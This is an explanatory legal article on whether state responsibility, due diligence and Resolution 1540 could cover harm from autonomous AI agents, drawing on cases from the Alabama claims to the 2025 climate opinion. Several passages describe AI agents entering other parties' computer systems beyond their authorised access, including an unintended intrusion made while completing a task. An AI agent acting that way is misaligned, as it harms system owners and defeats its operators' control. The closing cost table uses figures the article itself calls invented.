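# State due diligence and Resolution 1540 as models for harms from autonomous AI

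## How states answer for harm that others cause

State responsibility is the set of international rules on when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. Most of these rules concern what governments do themselves. But a state can also break the law when someone else causes harm, if it had a duty to prevent that harm and made no proper effort to do so. Lawyers call the care it must take due diligence. Due diligence usually comes up in cases of transboundary harm, which arises under one state's control and affects people in another, such as when fumes from a smelter drift over a border or raiders cross one.

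The UN Security Council has gone further for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to keep them from non-State actors, meaning individuals or entities not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

The people who framed these obligations had human wrongdoers in mind. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, entered other parties' computer systems, including a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It is unclear whether either obligation covers harm that no person ordered or harm that nobody can trace to its source.

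### Where a state's obligations come from

International law has no legislature, so anyone who claims that a state has a duty must point to the source of that duty. The usual starting point is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The article lists treaties, custom and general principles of law as sources, with judicial decisions and scholars' writings as secondary aids.

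A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, binds only the states that have agreed to it. Custom binds states generally, without any signature. The Peace Palace Library's introduction to legal research divides custom into a general practice and the acceptance of that practice as law, known as *opinio juris*. Due diligence is mostly a customary duty, so it applies broadly, but much about it remains open to argument because there is no single agreed text. There is only a record of what states have done and said and of how courts have understood the duty, and that record is short for AI agents.

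The Statute's list leaves out the Security Council. The list's wording dates from 1920 (International Court of Justice, 2019), before the Council existed. The Council's power nevertheless rests on a treaty, the UN Charter. Under Chapter VII, the Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39) and order measures short of armed force (Article 41). UN members agree in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, so a Chapter VII decision binds even states that had no vote on it and might never have signed a treaty to the same effect. Such a decision needs the votes of at least nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII, which is a large part of the resolution's appeal as a model for AI.

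### Attribution and breach

The standard text on what happens when a state fails to meet an obligation is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of jurists who write down existing international law and propose developments in it. Its Articles are not a treaty, but the General Assembly commended them to governments, as Maddocks notes in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, and courts treat many of them as statements of customary international law.

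Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means legally treating someone's conduct as the conduct of the state. A government's act can be attributable to the state and still be lawful, so breach must be established separately.

The Articles cover only the general conditions and consequences of a state breaking its obligations. The Commission left the obligations themselves to what it calls primary rules, such as a treaty against pollution or the customary duty to protect embassies. The Articles therefore do not contain the duty of due diligence or specify the level of care it requires.

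A state can be responsible for a breach without having intended it, unless the obligation itself requires a particular state of mind, as the definition of genocide does. Nor is there a general requirement of damage. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaks its promise by not enacting it, whether or not anyone can show a loss. Under Article 3, a state also cannot defend itself by appealing to its own legislation. If international law obliges a government to control an activity, the government cannot excuse its failure to do so on the ground that the activity was legal at home.

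States can be held responsible for failing to act, and the International Law Commission observed that claims over such failures are at least as numerous as claims over what states did. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in Albanian waters, because it knew, or must have known, of the mines and warned nobody.

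### AI agents and their operators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with tools, without step-by-step human direction. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* lists booking appointments, making purchases and writing code as typical uses, and singles out agents that can act on outside systems through programming interfaces and run their own code. The ability to act on outside systems matters for transboundary harm because an agent may run a command against a computer in another country before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot that suggests the command leaves a person to decide whether to run it.

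The operator is the person or company that develops or runs the agent. An agent may well have several operators. A laboratory in one country might train the model, a software firm in another build a product on it, and a customer in a third start it on a rented server. The laboratory can change how later copies behave, while the customer is usually the one who can stop the running copy right away, so a government that wants to prevent harm may need rules for both. Each country could also be a state of origin, meaning a state whose territory the harm comes from, or which has jurisdiction or control over its source.

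### Why a private company's agent is normally not the state's

The Commission started from the observation that a state cannot act by itself, so an act of the state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. The Articles on attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. Articles 4 to 10 refer to organs, persons, entities, groups or movements, while Article 11, on conduct that a state adopts as its own, names no actor. None mentions machines. On a literal reading, Articles 4 to 10 make a state answer only for what some person or body did with an AI agent, not for the agent's own act. This matters less when a government runs the agent than when a private company does, because a company's conduct is attributed to the state only if its connection with the state is strong enough.

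Article 4 covers organs of the state, from the cabinet down to a village police force. If an intelligence service runs an agent that damages a foreign power company's systems, the operation counts as the state's own conduct. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies the same reasoning to armies that fight with the help of AI. Attribution is harder when the agent does something the service did not want. Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the leading example, the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers murdered a French national after failing to extort money from him, and Mexico was responsible because they had acted under cover of their status as officers. Article 7 concerns officials, though, and an agent is not one, so the simpler argument is that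 running the agent was the service's own conduct, along with whatever followed from it. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, nevertheless treats attribution as a question that needs its own analysis, because these systems have a degree of autonomy that can escape direct human control. She also argues that a state can incur responsibility before it uses a system, by failing to ensure that developers design it to comply with international law.

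Under Article 5, a private company's conduct is attributable to the state if domestic law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company is acting in that capacity. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it polices but not when it sells tickets. Similarly, if a government delegated immigration control to an airline and the airline left the checks to an AI agent, a wrongful refusal at the gate would be attributable to the state, but a fault in the airline's pricing agent would not. The Commission called this category narrow and added that general regulation of an activity is not enough, so a licence to develop AI does not make a laboratory's conduct attributable to the state.

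Article 8 also attributes to a state the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a ministry pays a contractor to run an AI agent against a foreign government's network, the intrusion is attributed to the state. Money and dependence alone are not enough. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute to the United States all the conduct of the contras, the rebels whom the United States subsidised and supported. The court required proof of effective control over the particular operations. The Commission likewise concluded that a company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state owns the company. Government contracts, subsidies and even public ownership would therefore not be enough to attribute the conduct of most AI companies' agents to a state.

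The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a rival test in *Tadić* (1999), holding that overall control of an organised armed group, including a part in planning and supervising its operations, was enough. Zigane prefers this test where AI is involved, because opaque systems and eroding human control make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. This is a good practical argument, but the legal authority for the test is weak. The Commission noted that *Tadić* concerned individual criminal responsibility, and in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice expressly rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility.

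A company working for a government may have an agent that departs from its instructions. Under the Commission's guidance, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders generally does not take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The test is whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the operation, however, the act is attributable to the state even if its instructions were disobeyed. It is unclear how to apply this to a system that is useful because it works out its own steps, and a court could plausibly rule either way.

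Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes an act of the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own, though approval alone is not enough. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was at first a private act. It became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other state organs had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The same would apply if a government learned that a private company's AI agent was copying a rival state's files, declared the operation its own and kept it going.

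The remaining articles, on organs lent to another state, people who fill a vacuum of authority, and successful rebels, have little bearing on AI companies. Courts cannot add to the list, because the Commission described it as exhaustive. Outside these rules, a state does not answer for other people's conduct unless it has specially undertaken to. States have occasionally done so, as in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes them responsible for national activities in space even when private bodies carry them out. No general rule of that kind exists for AI.

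### The duty to prevent

Even when a private person's act is not attributed to a state, the state can be responsible for its own failure to prevent or punish it. In 1923 gunmen killed the Italian chairman and other members of a boundary commission on Greek territory, and the League of Nations asked a committee of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. The jurists answered that it is responsible only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and punish the criminals. The International Law Commission draws the same distinction for embassies. A host state is not responsible as such for private individuals who storm an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

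Under a duty of due diligence, a claimant has to attribute to the state only the conduct of officials who did nothing, or too little. Officials are organs of the state under Article 4, so their conduct meets the Commission's requirement of a human action or omission, whatever caused the damage. The injured state must show that the state of origin had a duty to prevent this sort of harm and failed to meet it. It does not have to show that an AI agent can act in law, or that the agent's operator had any link with a government.

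Whether the duty extends that far is contested. According to a Just Security article, states arguably must take care over the agents that people develop and deploy on their territory, including when harm comes from malfunction rather than misuse. The article concedes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Much of the difficulty is that a state may be able to foresee that agents of a certain kind will sometimes break into other people's systems, but not which agent will do so, when, or whose system it will break into.

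### Three cases

The answer depends heavily on the facts, and three situations recur.

- A known person uses an agent as a tool. Someone tells an agent to steal records from a foreign hospital, and it does. Here the agent is an instrument, and the state of origin is in much the same position as with any other criminal on its territory.
- An agent with a known operator commits an unintended act. A company gives its agent a legitimate task, and the agent enters a stranger's system as a way of completing it, although the company neither ordered nor wanted this.
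- An agent has no identifiable operator. Investigators may find the harm, and perhaps the server from which it came, but cannot trace it to any person or company. The account may be in a false name, or the people who started the agent may have lost track of it.

Harm that nobody intended differs from harm whose author cannot be found, although the two are easily confused because both leave the victim without an obvious culprit. An operator's lack of intent can defeat a criminal charge, or a claim under an obligation that requires intent, but it is no general defence in state responsibility. And when a company's AI agent causes harm unintentionally, a government can still find the company, inspect it, order it to stop and make it pay. If the government does none of this, other states can ask why.

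The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held in the *Yeager* case (1987) that attributing an act to a state requires identifying, with reasonable certainty, the actors and their association with the state. That is impossible when no operator can be found. Prevention is also harder, because the state of origin has nobody to license, warn or prosecute. The harm may still have been deliberate. A criminal who hides well and an agent that nobody controls can look the same from outside, and a victim may never learn which caused the harm. The rules could therefore be adequate for unintended acts but fail for untraceable ones. The reverse could also happen if a rule turns out to require a human wrongdoer but not a named one.

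The *Corfu Channel* case suggests that a claim against a state can succeed even when the culprit is unknown. The Court held Albania responsible although nobody had established who laid the mines. But the Court could infer that Albania knew about the mines because Albania watched its coast closely, and few governments watch the computers in their countries' commercial data centres as closely.

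## Due diligence as a duty of conduct

The *Corfu Channel* judgment is perhaps the best-known application of due diligence, but no treaty or judgment gives a universally accepted definition. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), the paper that proposed the subject to the International Law Commission, describes a duty or standard of vigilance over activities on a state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control, that are liable to harm the rights and interests of other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives two conditions: the state should have power over the source of the risk, and it should be aware of the risk or anticipate it. On these accounts, due diligence is the reasonable care a state must take to prevent activities under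 its jurisdiction or control from injuring other states, when it knows of or should anticipate the risk and has some power to reduce it.

### Effort and outcome

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means that the state has to make a proper effort but does not break the law merely because the effort fails. An obligation of result is stricter. A state that has promised to destroy a weapons stockpile by a fixed date breaks its promise if any weapons remain then, however hard its officials worked.

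In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave one of the clearest judicial statements of the difference between a duty of conduct and a duty of result. It advised that a state sponsoring a company to explore the international seabed for minerals does not have to achieve the company's compliance in every case, but must "exercise best possible efforts" to obtain it. A government that hosts an AI laboratory is in a similar position, except that it has usually not sponsored the laboratory. If one of the laboratory's agents damaged a foreign hospital's records, a duty of result would put the host government in breach at once. Under due diligence, the hospital's government would still have to show that the host government had failed to take some reasonable step.

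The Commission has found the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result awkward. Ridings recounts that Roberto Ago, who led its work on state responsibility in the 1970s, wrote the distinction into the draft articles. James Crawford, who led the work in its final years, urged great caution about it, and the Commission dropped it from the final text. Courts have continued to use it. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026), a speech by an Argentine member of the Commission, addresses the complaint that due diligence aims at a result yet operates as a standard of conduct. Oyarzábal thinks there is no paradox, because the required conduct is itself the result. If a rule requires a state to inspect a plant, a court asks only whether the state inspected it.

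Under strict liability, a state must compensate for harm regardless of its efforts to prevent it. For example, the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects requires a launching state to pay for damage that its satellite does on the ground. The state may owe this money even if its conduct was entirely lawful, whereas a state that misses an obligation of result has acted wrongfully. No strict liability treaty covers AI agents.

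Companies use "due diligence" in a different sense. A buyer carries out due diligence on a firm's accounts before a takeover. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should identify the harm their business may do to people, act on it and account for what they did. In both cases the company does the checking, and international law does not normally require it to. A state, by contrast, has a legal duty of due diligence to other states. A laboratory that tests an agent before release has therefore carried out its own due diligence, but its government may still have done nothing. The two can overlap, because a government may meet part of its duty by passing a law that makes companies check their products. Oyarzábal doubts whether anyone can clearly separate them.

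### From a warship to a pulp mill

Ridings traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality in war and the treatment of foreigners and their property. The best known dispute arose from the American Civil War, in which Britain was neutral. In 1862 a shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, built a warship for the Confederacy. American officials sent the British government evidence of its purpose, but the ship left on a supposed trial trip before anyone stopped it. It took on its guns in the Azores, became the *Alabama*, and captured or destroyed more than sixty merchant ships.

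In the Treaty of Washington (1871), Britain and the United States sent the resulting claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. Article VI required a neutral government to use due diligence to prevent the fitting out of such ships within its jurisdiction. In 1872 the arbitrators found that Britain had failed to do so, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the losses caused by the *Alabama* and two other cruisers. They rejected Britain's defence that its law had given the government too little power to act. A government with no statutory power to stop a dangerous AI agent should expect the same defence to fail.

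The Alabama award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The due diligence rule it applied came from the 1871 Treaty of Washington, in which Britain declared that it did not accept the rule as law already in force in 1862. British officials had also been warned about one particular ship, whereas a government that hosts many AI developers may hear of a dangerous agent only after it has caused damage.

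In 1928, Max Huber gave the duty a broader basis as sole arbitrator in the *Island of Palmas* case, a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over an island. He reasoned that a state's exclusive authority over its territory comes with a duty to protect the rights of other states there. Because he was deciding who owned the island, he did not have to apply this duty to anyone's conduct.

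*Trail Smelter* concerned actual damage to crops and trees in Washington State, caused by sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia valley from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to put the matter to a tribunal, which in 1938 awarded $78,000 for damage since the beginning of 1932. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It made Canada responsible for seeing that the smelter complied. It also limited emissions and required the company to keep instruments recording the weather and the gas.

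The *Trail Smelter* tribunal did not ask whether Canadian officials had been careless, although UNIDIR presents the case as one about due diligence. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found. The award supports a duty not to allow serious cross-border injury, but it gives little guidance on how much effort satisfies that duty. Its requirement of clear and convincing evidence would also be hard to meet for a state claiming that an AI agent came from another country, whereas the smelter's owner was never in doubt.

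Knowledge and capacity became central in the *Tehran Hostages* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1980. The Court found that Iran had broken the law even before Iran adopted the seizure of the US embassy as its own, because the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic and consular relations obliged it to take appropriate steps to protect the embassy and consulates. On 4 November 1979, militants overran the embassy in about three hours while its staff called for help and none came. In paragraph 68 of its judgment, the Court found that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's appeals that they had to act urgently, had the means to meet their obligations, and completely failed to meet them. The Court had good evidence that the authorities had the means, because they had restored the embassy to American control after an attack that February.

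These findings transfer fairly easily to a government that learns from a foreign ministry that an AI agent in a local data centre is attacking a hospital, and that has the legal and practical power to have the agent shut down. They help less with a government that acted late and did only a little. The Court thought that Iran's inaction came from more than negligence or a lack of means, so it did not have to decide how much effort would have been enough.

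In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the River Uruguay, which forms its border with Argentina. Only one went into operation at the disputed site. A 1975 treaty between the two countries required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission, and to notify Argentina through it, before allowing such projects. The Court held that Uruguay had broken these procedural obligations, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of Uruguay's obligations to protect the river from pollution. Argentina wanted the operating mill dismantled, but the Court considered its finding of a procedural breach sufficient redress.

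In its judgment, the court traced the customary principle of preventing environmental harm to the due diligence required of a state in its territory (paragraph 101). It said that the obligation requires states to adopt proper rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them on public and private operators. It also recognised that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, used much the same language about rules and enforcement in a resolution on environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction.

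Uruguay's breach in the Pulp Mills case shows that a state can violate a procedural duty even when nobody proves damage. If a rule required an assessment, a government could therefore be at fault for letting a risky AI system go ahead without one. But the case concerned pulp mills on a river, and no court has yet accepted the argument for extending its reasoning to AI agents.

### The steps in the 2001 articles

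The Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contain the most detailed list of what prevention involves. They grew out of a project that the Commission kept separate from its Articles on state responsibility. According to Ridings, the project's first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, started from the idea that some useful and legitimate activities should continue despite a risk of harm abroad. That is a common view of AI development too. In 1997 the Commission divided the subject into prevention and liability, and finished the articles on prevention first.

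Article 3 requires the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. According to the commentary, which UNIDIR cites, the state must exert its best efforts but need not guarantee that no harm will occur. The other articles break this effort into steps. The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, so applying them to most AI agents means reasoning by analogy.

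Article 6 requires the state's prior authorisation for hazardous activities, including major changes to them and activities already under way when the rule came in. If an operator ignores the conditions of its authorisation, the state must act, and where necessary end the authorisation. A state that hosts AI developers would need to license agents that could seriously damage systems abroad, and a developer would have to apply again before giving a licensed agent much wider access to tools or networks. Licensing would work less well when a model becomes hazardous only after a customer connects it to other systems, because the customer may be in another country, where the developer's licence has no effect.

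Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. Article 2 defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a government could not approve an agent simply because a catastrophe seemed unlikely. For an AI agent, the assessment would have to cover whether it stays within the systems it has permission to use and whether the operator can stop it. A government that accepted the developer's answers without checking them would struggle to show the vigilance that the Court described in *Pulp Mills*. Many governments would have to hire or borrow people able to do that checking.

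If the assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm, Article 8 requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the relevant technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their response before making its decision. This is hard to apply to AI. A mill affects the people downstream, but an agent with internet access might cause harm in almost any country, so the host government would have to notify every state or guess which ones to notify. Six months is also a long time for developers who release new models several times a year. Article 14 allows a state to withhold data vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, provided that it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. Much of the useful information about AI may fall under that exception.

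Under Article 9, the states concerned consult, at the request of any of them, to find acceptable measures. If they fail, the state of origin may still authorise the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account. Under Article 11, a state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds to think it is at risk may request notification, giving its reasons. A government worried about an AI agent developed abroad could use such a procedure to ask for a delay or for limits on what the agent may do. It would get a hearing and a documented explanation, which most governments could not count on from a foreign laboratory.

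Article 5 calls for suitable monitoring mechanisms, and Article 12 requires the states concerned to keep exchanging information while the activity continues. The Court said in *Pulp Mills* that a state must monitor a project's effects throughout its life. Monitoring matters a great deal for AI agents because testing before release does not reveal everything they do afterwards. A host state would need incident reports from developers, access to records of what agents did, and the power to order a system withdrawn.

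**Warn in an emergency.** Article 16 requires contingency plans, and Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected by an emergency without delay and by the fastest means it has. This step seems the easiest to apply to autonomous AI. A few hours' notice may allow a hospital abroad to disconnect its systems, and a warning is useful even before anyone has traced the agent to an operator. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so it would have to require developers and data centres to report to it quickly.

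The steps differ in legal weight. The Court has endorsed environmental assessment as a general requirement. In its 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it added that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm must notify and consult the potentially affected state in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The six-month wait has no comparable backing, so a state that skipped it for an AI system would have a much better defence than one that had made no assessment.

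### One general duty, several duties, or a standard

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a general duty that applies in every field, a set of separate duties in separate areas of law, or only a standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation. The answer affects what a state injured by an AI agent would have to prove.

The case for a general duty starts from sovereignty. If a state alone has authority over its territory, other states cannot go in and stop what injures them, so they must be able to rely on that state to do it. Huber's reasoning applies whether the injury comes from a raider or a smelter. Oyarzábal observes that reasonableness, control, good government and foreseeability have accompanied due diligence since the late nineteenth century. Ridings suggests that one could treat due diligence as a general principle of law that produces specific duties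 in different fields. On this view, a state injured by autonomous AI can invoke the duty without waiting for an AI treaty.

Those who see separate duties can reply that courts were nearly always applying a particular rule. The *Alabama* arbitrators applied the Treaty of Washington, and the judges in *Tehran Hostages* applied the Vienna Conventions. The duties also differed in content. An embassy is entitled to protection from any intrusion, whereas the law on cross-border pollution tolerates harm below a significant level. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, explain that the International Law Association, a scholarly body, set up a study group to find out how far the fields share an understanding of due diligence. According to Oyarzábal, the association discontinued the group because it had no workable method of comparing the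 fields. He urges the Commission to work out which elements it can properly carry from environmental law into general law, and to be open about its method, so that it does not distort them. If the duties are separate, AI agents may not be covered by any duty until states agree on a rule for them.

Part of the argument for treating due diligence as a standard is grammatical, since diligence has to be diligence in doing something. A court cannot find that a state was careless without saying what it should have taken care to do. Ridings notes that the Commission, when it finished its work on state responsibility, treated due diligence as a standard that varies with the context and the underlying rule. Kulesza, writing in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal*, also calls it a deliberately flexible standard. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, distinguishes the standard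 in general international law from the obligations of due diligence in special regimes, so accepting one does not rule out the other.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the prevention of significant environmental harm as a customary duty and due diligence as the standard of conduct that the duty requires. Several states had argued for more, including a duty that extended beyond the environment and had no threshold of significant harm. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asks whether the Court left room for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or confined due diligence to a standard of conduct.

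The view that due diligence is a standard seems to fit the judgments best, and it does not necessarily defeat a claim about an AI agent. In Oyarzábal's framing, the broad foundation is the no-harm rule, the obligation not to allow harmful activities within a state's jurisdiction or control. The prevention principle applies this rule to the environment, and due diligence is the standard for judging whether a state has complied. An injured state would then rely on the no-harm rule and show a breach by showing a lack of due diligence. It would still have to persuade a court that the rule covers the kind of damage that AI agents do.

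### The Commission's current project

The International Law Commission put due diligence on its long-term programme in 2024, based on a proposal by Ridings, a New Zealand barrister. The proposal lists the development of AI, along with space and global health, among the new areas where due diligence is relevant. One reason it gives for the study is that the legal nature, scope and content of the obligation are not well defined. In May 2025 the Commission moved the topic to its active programme and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports on a topic.

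Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, is introductory. According to the International Law Commission, it discusses method and terminology, reviews earlier work, surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later. The Commission's members debated it in July. On 6 July, Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a categorical position on whether due diligence is a primary obligation or part of the law of responsibility. He asked for a more prescriptive second report that would separate due diligence from the no-harm rule, and for closer study of when a state ought to have known of a risk. In his view, states should be expected to know more as technology improves.

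As of October 2026, the International Law Commission's project on due diligence has no draft text. The documents listed for the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* include drafts on several other topics, but on due diligence only a report by Penelope Ridings and a chapter of the Commission's annual report. The Commission issued the final annual report on 14 September. The General Assembly's legal committee, where governments comment on the Commission's work, will discuss it from 26 to 28 October, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The Commission has asked states and international organisations for examples of practice, which Ridings will use for her second report. Governments that license AI developers, or that have warned one another about AI agents, could send examples of this, and governments that think no such duty exists could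 put their objections on record.

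## How much care a state must take

Due diligence requires reasonable care, but care that is reasonable for one state may be too little for another, or for the same state ten years later. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) called due diligence a "variable concept" in its 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (paragraph 117). It explained that new scientific or technical knowledge can make earlier precautions inadequate, and that riskier activities need more care. Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it, so a state that sponsors a mining company must take more care as the work proceeds.

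A government could grade AI agents in a similar way. An agent that drafts letters for a person to approve needs little attention from the state, while one that can run commands on other people's computers needs a great deal. Tests that a government designed for agents doing short, simple tasks might be inadequate a year or two later.

Besson divides the assessment into two steps. A court first asks what any reasonably well-organised government would have done, which sets a minimum for every state. It then adjusts the requirement for the particular state, mainly according to the state's knowledge, capacity and control over the source of the harm, and the harm's probability and severity. She adds the vulnerability of the victims, which matters most in human rights law. Under an older standard, a government only had to look after others as carefully as it looked after itself. Besson says the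 modern standard is different, so a government that lets AI agents damage foreign hospitals cannot defend itself by showing that it neglects its own hospitals too.

### What the state knew, and what it should have known

The leading judgment on when a state knows enough to have a duty to act is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called *Bosnia v. Serbia*. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, though it did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been complicit in it.

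Under paragraph 431 of the judgment, the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Nobody had proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, but the Court held that they could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and that this was enough to trigger the duty.

This helps a state harmed by an AI agent, because it suggests that the state of origin need not have known which agent would cause harm, or when. But the Serbian leaders knew who the likely killers were and whom they threatened. A regulator who knows only that some agents will occasionally break into other people's systems has much vaguer knowledge. That knowledge might oblige the government to pass rules and require testing, but it could hardly oblige it to stop a particular agent before anyone had complained about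 it.

The injured state still has to prove what the other government knew or should have known. In *Corfu Channel* the Court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself establish knowledge or shift the burden of proof, but does let the victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Kreuzer's *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (2024) likewise rejects a presumption of knowledge but accepts a duty to have known.

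In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm (paragraph 283). If this duty applies to AI, a government that had the means to test powerful agents but never did so could not use its lack of test results as a defense.

### What the state could do

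In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court first considered a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide (paragraph 430). That capacity depends partly on distance and on the strength of political and other links. It also has legal limits, since a state may act only as international law permits. Serbia had unusually strong links with the Bosnian Serb forces, which it had armed and financed, and it did nothing to restrain them. A state in Serbia's position could not escape responsibility by proving that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

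That reasoning suits AI agents well, because the developer, the computers and the customer are often in different countries. If the developer's government could have required better safeguards, it should not be able to excuse itself by showing that the customer would have found another model. In 2025 the Court quoted paragraph 430 when explaining the duty to prevent environmental harm, so the passage is no longer confined to genocide, although the Court warned in 2007 that it was not setting out a general rule for every duty to prevent (paragraph 429).

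Limited means can excuse much of a state's failure to prevent harm. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States complained that arms were passing through Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. The Court observed that the United States, with far greater resources, had been unable to stop the traffic, which suggested how little Nicaragua could do. A small state could make a similar argument if a large state's security agencies had also failed to detect an AI agent.

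In its climate opinion, the Court also treated capability as a key factor, without simply dividing states into developed and developing. It considered each state's circumstances relevant and said that the required care increases with a state's capacity. States are expected to use readily available technology that can reduce a risk, though its cost may be crucial in deciding what is reasonable for a particular state. Limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption (paragraph 292).

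Control is related to capacity but separate from it. Besson notes that control may be physical, economic, technical or legal, and that a state normally has less of it over events abroad than on its own territory. Even a government with excellent engineers has little control over a model that anyone can download and run in another country. But a government may have complete physical control over a data center without any AI expertise, because its police can enter the building and have the power cut off.

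### How likely and how bad

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the care a state must take increases with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm (paragraph 275). It held that the standard for climate change is "stringent" (paragraph 138) because the risk was urgent, affected every state, and was established beyond dispute by the reports of the UN's climate science panel.

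Harms from autonomous AI may be comparably severe, but the science is much less settled, so a state could not claim the same stringent standard for AI in general just by citing paragraph 138. It would do better to identify a particular danger backed by good evidence, such as agents entering systems without authorisation.

The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention include a low probability of disaster in their definition of risk. The commentary associates this kind of risk with ultra-hazardous activities and excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm from the articles' scope.

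A state must also take more care when disaster is possible. According to the commentary to Article 3, care should be proportional to the risk, and ultra-hazardous activities require much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. The Commission gave no figure for a low probability and relied instead on what a properly informed observer would or should have known. That standard is difficult to apply when well-informed observers disagree as widely as they do about AI.

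### Expected harm and the cost of precaution

Economists decide how much precaution is worth taking by comparing its cost with the reduction in expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a version of this test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose.

Suppose a company's AI agent can act on systems outside the company, and the company's government is considering two rules. The first would require testing and monitoring, which would cost $3 million a year. The second would limit the agent to systems whose owners have agreed to its presence, which would cost another $20 million a year in lost business. These figures are invented.

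| Danger | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Effect of the rule | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shuts down a foreign hospital network | 2% | $400 million | $8 million | Testing cuts the chance to 0.5% | $6 million |
| The same, with testing in place | 0.5% | $400 million | $2 million | Confinement removes the remaining chance | $2 million |
| Disaster, if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | $500 billion | $50 million | Confinement halves the chance | $25 million |
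| Disaster, if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | $500 billion | $0.5 million | Confinement halves the chance | $0.25 million |

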